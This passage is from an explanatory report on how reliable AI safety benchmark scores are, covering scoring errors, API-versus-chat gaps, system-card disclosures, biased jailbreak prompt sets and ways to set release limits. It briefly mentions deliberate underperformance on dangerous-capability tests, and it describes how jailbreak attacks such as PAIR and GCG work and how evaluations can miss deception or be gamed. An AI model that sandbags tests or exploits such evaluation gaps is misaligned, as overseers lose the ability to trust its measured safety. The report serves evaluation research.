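The 95 percent interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable. The interval is wide mostly because the sample has only five models and four benchmarks. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to only 0.51, but the projection depends on the same uncertain estimates.

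### From the March version to the October version

The March 12, 2026 version of the study reported a coefficient of 0.000 (interval 0 to 0.752) and concluded that the models' safety rankings reversed completely across benchmarks. The October version reported 0.251 and drew a more cautious conclusion.

The coefficient changed because Gringras excluded 2,696 of the original 62,808 records in October. For 2,000 of them, all from the sycophancy test, the service had supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Another 66 contained the wrong prompt, 625 were empty, and five had no usable verdict from the judge. With these records included, the coefficient is still 0.00, so new scoring can't account for the change.

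The Gemini error probably mattered most. The old data combined one model's scores on three benchmarks with another model's score on the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro was the safest model overall on its three benchmarks. The lowest direct sycophancy score was 6 percent in the March version and 11 percent in October, so the 6 percent presumably belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Treating the two as a single model that was safest on most tests and worst on another would have made the rankings look less consistent than they were. The October calculation leaves Gemini out because it includes only models with a score on every benchmark.

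Each version's interval includes the other version's estimate, so the two results don't contradict each other. The revision changed some other findings. All three scaffolds appeared to reduce sycophancy in the March version, by 2.1 to 2.5 points, but only the critic made a significant difference in the October version, at 2.1 points.

### The specification curves

Gringras used two specification curves to check whether the scaffold effects depended on how the data were analyzed. The main curve covers all 18 combinations of three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers. The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of a safe answer with a scaffold by the odds without one. A value below 1 means the scaffold reduced measured safety.

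For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62, and the effect was significant in all 18 analyses. Of the other scaffolds, the critic had a significant effect in 15 analyses and ReAct in 12.

The second curve varied nine choices over five models and contains 384 analyses, 256 of which include map-reduce. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in 233 of these. The critic significantly improved safety in 74.2 percent of analyses, although the main study had found a small decrease. The map-reduce finding is therefore robust to these choices, but the direction of the critic's effect is uncertain.

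The two curves cover only some of the 29 kinds of choice that Gringras had listed in advance. None of the 18 main analyses restores the missing answer options, so their agreement can't show whether map-reduce made the models less safe or only changed the test.

Another possible source of bias is that Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. With Opus excluded from the results, the effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains significant. The small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant.

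### From programming interfaces to chat products

Evaluators usually test a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests directly. Most people use a chat product, where the company adds a system prompt and perhaps other software. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether API scores carry over to chat products by comparing seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching models available through APIs.

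The nine benchmarks included BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and tests of knowledge and mathematics. To limit the work, the researchers used 858 items chosen to represent six of the benchmarks, plus samples from the other three. They sent each prompt five times by each route, with all requests for an item sent within seconds of one another. They started every chat request in a new window with memory switched off, and scored both sets of answers using the same procedure.

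Scores were on average 3.4 points higher through the API than through the chat products. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Answers from the chat products were also less consistent. Two runs of the same item were 2.1 points less likely to be both right or both wrong.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. They added system prompts that had circulated publicly and, in a smaller test on BBQ and a reasoning benchmark, varied the sampling and reasoning settings. These changes sometimes affected the scores but did not reliably make them match the chat results. Outside evaluators therefore can't count on reproducing a chat product's behavior by adjusting API settings.

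The cause of the gap is unclear. Companies don't reveal which version of a model answers in a chat window, so some of the difference could come from comparing two slightly different models. The published system prompts may also have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they asked the model not to use it.

The 3.4-point average combines capability and safety-related tests, so it shouldn't be subtracted from a safety score. The gap also varied between systems and benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues report that rankings can differ between the two routes. A published safety lead of only a few points may not hold for the products people use.

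### Dangerous capabilities and deception

None of the three studies tested whether a model would help to build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or deceive its developers. The cybersecurity questions come closest, but they mostly test knowledge and the analysis of known threats. Gringras chose bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusal because they are easier to measure, and argues that if their scores depend on format, scores for more dangerous behaviour may too. This is a good reason to check, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be or in which direction.

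The mechanical failures seem the most likely to carry over to other fields, although Berriche and colleagues note that they did not test any. A stop sequence can cut off an answer about weapons just as it can one about firewalls. The common set-up raised the average score on all eight of their benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points. If the same faults affected a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, they would usually make models look less dangerous than they are.

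The results are harder to apply to tests in which an agent completes a task, such as breaking into a simulated network. These tests often check whether the agent succeeded, so a parser is less likely to misread an answer letter. But success can depend heavily on the tools, the time limit and the scaffold. Gringras notes that leading AI companies already use scaffolds when testing for dangerous capabilities, while the scores they publish for bias or truthfulness usually come from direct questions.

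Tests for deception differ even more from the tests these audits covered. The cybersecurity auditors could find most of the errors because a capable model had scored close to zero on questions with known answers. In a deception test, developers hope for a score close to zero, so an empty or truncated output could be mistaken for good behaviour, and nobody would have a reason to check it.

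## What evaluators disclose and the remedies they propose

Someone has to look at how the test ran to find out that an empty output was counted as good behaviour. Most people outside the company that built the model have only the system card, the document the company publishes when it releases the model.

### One jailbreak test in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of known jailbreaks. The test uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, which are language models instructed to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the tested model refused to give unsafe help. The table lists what this description includes and leaves out.

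| Part of the pipeline | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Their origin and the areas of risk (biology, violence and cybersecurity) | The prompts themselves |
| Model | That it ran without the product's extra safeguards | System message and sampling settings |
| Scoring | The definition of the score | The judge or parser and its instructions |
| Repeats | – | Number of runs per prompt |
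| Error bars | 95 percent intervals | How OpenAI calculated them |

A reader can't rerun this test or re-score its outputs. It is possible to estimate the size of the test, though, because an ordinary interval depends only on the score p and the number of prompts n. If the interval extends a distance w to either side of the score,

n ≈ p(1 − p) × (1.96 / w)²

A score of 95 percent, plus or minus 2 percentage points, would imply a test of about 456 prompts. That estimate would be wrong if OpenAI's intervals account for repeated runs or groups of similar prompts. Ordinary intervals would also leave out any variation from the judge.

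Evaluators have good reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret, since attackers could use them and later models might train on them. These reasons apply much less to the judge prompt or the number of repeats. Leaving out the judge prompt is a serious gap, because changing only that prompt in Zhang's experiment moved one model's harmful-response rate from 13 to 38 percent.

Many evaluators disclose little about the uncertainty in their results. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

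### Prompts selected against older models

OpenAI's jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which can make a newer model look safer by comparison. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 200 of 1,000 possible attacks, but only 50 attacks defeat both. If the evaluator tests them only on the 200 attacks that defeat the older model, that model refuses none and the newer one refuses 75 percent. Over all 1,000 attacks, each would refuse 80 percent.

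OpenAI acknowledges that the older models are expected to score lower because the test was built to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. These prompts check whether Astra learned to resist only the attacks it trained on, but they don't remove its advantage over the older models. The card's main set of difficult conversations has a similar bias, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

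In a separate announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap of 32.5 points is larger than most of the effects that defensible choices had in the experiments above. But if OpenAI chose these requests the same way as the fixed jailbreak set, some of the gap would come from the selection. An evaluator could check this by collecting an equal number of attacks designed against each model.

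A less harmful kind of selection is to remove the examples on which all the evaluator's models are consistently safe. OpenAI did this when it adapted StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, for the GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025. The filtering lowers every score and widens the gaps between models, but it doesn't change the order of the models used in the filtering. If two models fail on 10 and 20 of 1,000 examples, they score 99 and 98 percent. After the evaluator removes 800 examples that neither model failed, they score 95 and 90 percent. However, the filtered scores are not comparable with published results from the full test.

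### Scores that change between system cards

OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in the Astra card with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It therefore includes new scores for some older models in the same tables, which is the right way to compare them. The older models tested may be later versions than those OpenAI first released, so their scores can differ from the ones published at launch.

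The main measure has changed in both name and definition. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI called it "not_unsafe" and checked whether the model's output broke company policy. The measure is called the "safe completion rate" in the Astra card and covers the model's actions as well as its response. A reader comparing the two cards might attribute a difference to the model when part of it came from the wider definition.

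Corrections can also change a score after publication. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The card's change log records the correction but not what was misconfigured or what the old values were. Without the log, a reader with an older copy would not have known why the figures differed.

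The GPT-5.2 card shows how a developer's own checks can be one-sided. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on the filtered jailbreak test, so OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than its predecessor, and the card mentions no similar investigation. If a developer looks for grader errors mainly when a score is disappointing, errors that raise the model's score are more likely to remain. A fairer check would sample outputs from both models, including those the grader passed.

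### Which version the test describes

A safety score also depends on which safeguards were switched on. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. For the previous generation, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1. Those results describe the shared model but may not match what a Fable user would see.

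On the same test, one version of a model may rarely refuse while another refuses every request. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate classifiers that check requests rarely refused to help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request on that test, as did every version with the full production safeguards.

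Averaging the results over these configurations would be meaningless, because the classifiers are part of the product and a test without them measures only what happens if an attacker gets past them. SecureBio reported both results, so readers can see that the early version relied almost entirely on the classifiers for this task.

Outside evaluators have scored refusals in different ways. When Claude Fable 5 declined a question, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included all of these fallback answers in its scores. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

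On one test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of them, and the switch to a second model was recorded in a separate log event rather than in the response. An evaluator who stored only the responses wouldn't have known which model wrote each one. These were capability tests, but a safety evaluator who made the same mistake would be measuring a mixture of two models.

Some outside groups record such details across companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' tests. It reports that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not test for chemical risks. Such comparisons help identify missing tests, but judging whether a reported score is stable requires much more detail about each test.

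Newer documents make it easier to see which tests matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess its biology thresholds from "additional informational assessments". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out the model's full abilities) and deliberate underperformance. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret without knowing about both.

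### Official guidance and joint tests

Government bodies have mostly worked on evaluation methods rather than pass marks. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share evaluation details and limit their claims to what the results support. Evaluators who followed this voluntary advice would fill most of the gaps in the table above.

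The UK AI Security Institute has released a statistical tool, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. It fits a hierarchical model that groups test items into tasks and tasks into broader areas, so the estimate for a task with few runs also uses data from related tasks. An evaluator can add the prompt template or judge as another level to estimate how much scores vary across templates or judges. With only three or four templates, that estimate depends heavily on the evaluator's starting assumptions.

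The international network of AI safety institutes has also run joint tests. In a 2025 exercise, teams from several countries tested two models in ten languages, compared a judge model's labels with those of human readers, and concluded that human checks were still necessary. The exercise tells us less about how different set-ups affect results, because the readers changed along with the language. To measure that effect, two institutes would have to test the same model in the same language, each with its own pipeline, and then exchange their stored outputs.

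### A model near a release limit

How useful a remedy is depends on the decision it has to support, and some release decisions have no numerical limit. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts carry out biology projects with the model's help. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. For an earlier model, the estimate was 8.4 days.

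Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, but objects that it isn't clear what result would have reached it. This ambiguity matters more than the width of the error bars, because an evaluator can't calculate the chance of being on the wrong side of an unstated threshold. A limit on a harmful-response rate is easier to analyse.

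Suppose a developer will release a model only if its harmful-response rate is below 3 percent. The evaluator sends 400 requests under each of ten equally defensible templates and gets these invented rates:

1.0, 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.0 and 5.5 percent

The mean is 2.6 percent and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. The model falls below the limit with seven templates and above it with three. Researchers have proposed four ways of dealing with results like these.

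### One fixed protocol

Under a fixed protocol, everyone uses the same set-up, so differences between scores can't come from different templates or judges. HarmBench does this for attacks and defences by fixing the requests, the output length and the judge. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does it for ten multiple-choice capability tests and gives a reason for each setting. Some models do poorly with lettered options, so OLMES also scores each model on the text of the answers and keeps the higher of the two scores.

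For the model near the limit, a fixed protocol gives a clear answer that may be wrong. If the standard template is one of the seven low ones, the model passes every time, and repeating the test won't reveal that it would fail with other templates. Even with the template fixed, 400 requests are too few to exclude a rate of 3 percent. If eight responses are harmful, the measured rate is 2 percent, and the exact 95 percent interval is about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. Excluding 3 percent would take more than 1,000 requests.

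AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, partly avoids the problem of judge error by grading most systems relative to reference models. If its judges are too strict, they will probably also flag more of the reference models' responses, so the comparison changes less than the raw rate. This works only to the extent that the judges treat the models alike. When judges are imperfect, a release limit of "no more than half the reference rate" would therefore be more reliable than a fixed percentage, although it would provide little information about absolute risk.

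Fixed protocols also need maintenance. Beyer and colleagues found that HarmBench and another widely used implementation of a jailbreak method often fail to filter out attacks that a real user couldn't send, such as those containing the chat template's control tokens. They also report that researchers tend to write their own code because the standard toolkits are inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. Academics get little career credit for maintaining a toolkit, so these problems can last for years.

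A standard test can also become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two tests of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model, because recent models score close to the maximum. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well. A new test can separate them again, but its results can't be compared with older ones, and the protocol was fixed to allow that comparison.

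### An average over many prompts

The argument for averaging scores across prompt wordings is that no single wording can represent all the others. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions and found that the models' ranking depended on the paraphrase. They recommend the mean only for some purposes. A company that can choose its own prompt for a product may care more about a model's best score, while someone developing a model for many users needs to know how it performs on typical prompts.

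For the model near the limit, the 95 percent interval for the mean runs from 1.6 to 3.6 percent, so the evaluator can't conclude that the average rate is below 3 percent. Reporting this is more honest than reporting a pass from one template. The interval accounts only for the choice of template, and would be wider if it also accounted for the choice of the 400 requests.

The number of templates needed for a given precision is roughly

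k = (1.96 × s / w)²

where s is the standard deviation across templates and w is the distance from the mean to the end of the interval. If the mean stayed at 2.6 percent, the evaluator would need w to be below 0.4 points, which takes about 45 templates and 18,000 responses. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) is built on the same idea. It uses the variation seen in early samples to estimate how many more prompts an evaluator needs.

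Statistical models can reduce the cost considerably. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs only some of the combinations of template and question and predicts the rest. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(template effect − question difficulty))

PromptEval uses each answer to help estimate both the effect of its template and the difficulty of its question. On MMLU, it could accurately estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about 28,000 responses, as many as it takes to test two templates, instead of 1.4 million.

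The saving may not carry over to rare harmful responses. With 400 requests, the same budget would be 800 responses, or eight for each of 100 templates. If 2.6 percent of responses were harmful, the 800 would include about 21 harmful ones, and roughly four templates in five would have none. The method could still estimate the overall mean, but the responses would provide very little information about which templates are dangerous.

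A mean also doesn't show which requests succeed. A rate of 2.5 percent could mean that every request has a small chance of succeeding, or that ten of the 400 requests succeed every time. If those ten all concern nerve agents, most people would consider the model unsafe to release, whatever its average. Evaluators who report a mean can show this by also publishing the success rate for each request or category.

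### The worst case

Zhou and colleagues prefer to count a request as unsafe if any of its wordings draws a harmful response. In the invented case, between 5.5 and 26 percent of requests would then count as unsafe, so the model would exceed a 3 percent limit. But that limit might make little sense for a worst-case measure, because a developer who accepts a 3 percent average risk hasn't decided how much risk to accept from an attacker who tries ten templates.

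The result also depends on how many templates the evaluator tries. If template rates followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the highest of ten would average about 4.7 percent, and the highest of 100 about 6.0 percent. A developer could therefore make the model look safer by trying fewer templates. A worst-case limit needs to specify how many templates are tried and, ideally, who tries them.

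OpenAI does something like this in its test of attackers that adapt over several turns. It reports the model's success rate for different numbers of attempts, counting a success only if the model avoids unsafe help in all of them. These rates are more useful than a single worst-case figure because readers can look up the number of attempts they are worried about.

The same card shows how much the choice of summary statistic matters. On a test of indirect prompt injection, the average rate of resisting attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, a gain of under 4 points. If attacks succeeded independently, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2 to 81 percent. Real attacks aren't independent, because one weakness can make many of them work, so these figures only illustrate the difference. An average close to 100 percent can still leave a persistent attacker with a reasonable chance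 of succeeding.

### Registered choices and full logs

Gringras listed the possible choices before the study and then published specification curves. Registering choices in advance prevents an evaluator from trying several set-ups and reporting the most favourable one. Suppose a model's true average rate is 4 percent and the rate varies between templates as before. With one randomly chosen template, the model would fall below the 3 percent limit about 23 percent of the time. If the evaluator tried five templates and reported the lowest rate, the model would pass about 73 percent of the time.

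The developer also has to register how it will use the results to decide whether to release the model. The invented model passes if the rule is "most set-ups must be below 3 percent", because seven out of ten are, but it fails if the rule is "the whole interval for the mean must be below 3 percent". Both rules are defensible, and registration only stops the developer from choosing between them after seeing the results. For a dangerous model, the second rule seems better because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

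Ulurmak and Kurban want evaluators to fix the number of attack attempts in advance and to follow the same model versions over time. Following the same version is difficult with hosted models. As the Fable 5 results show, a different model from the one the evaluator requested can handle a request, and evaluators can detect this only by checking the logs.

Full logs also help to find errors that nobody listed in advance, such as Gringras's parser reading the word "I" as an answer. Publishing logs of tests on weapons could be dangerous, so developers can give them to outside testers instead, although readers then have to trust that the testers saw everything. SecureBio's report includes the dates on which SecureBio received the model and later versions, so readers can at least see that the configuration changed between its first findings and the release.

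### The cost in model calls

These remedies require few model calls for direct requests but many for attacks, as the table shows for 400 requests. PAIR is an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to defeat another. Beyer and colleagues report that it takes up to 60 attempts per request, each with a call to the attacker, the target and the judge.

| Test | Calls to the tested model | Calls to the judge |
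|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, one template, one judge prompt | 400 | 400 |
| One template, twelve judge prompts | 400 | 4,800 |
| Ten templates, one judge prompt | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Ten templates, ten judge prompts | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| PAIR, one set-up | up to 24,000 | up to 24,000 |
| PAIR, ten set-ups | up to 240,000 | up to 240,000 |

Varying the judge prompt requires no new responses from the tested model, so developers have little excuse for using only one. The number of prompts needed for a precise estimate differs greatly between models. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3's rates had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across judge prompts. Estimating its average rate to within plus or minus 2 points would take about 75 prompts and 30,000 judge calls, if the prompts are a fair sample. GPT-4.1's rates varied so little that one prompt would be enough.

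Attacks that use a model's internal calculations need even more computation. With its usual settings, the attack GCG runs the model's network 256,000 times per request, about as many runs as it takes to write 512 answers of 500 tokens each. Many university groups would be unable to repeat this for ten templates on 400 requests. They could test the attack fully under one set-up and use a small random sample of requests to check whether the other set-ups give similar results.

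Many researchers save money by testing fewer requests, but this can raise the total cost. Beyer and colleagues point out that when each paper selects its own requests, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own selection to compare them fairly. They suggest releasing new datasets with small, fixed subsets for people who can't afford the full test. A shared subset of 100 requests would still give wide error bars, but groups could combine their results without paying to repeat the same runs.
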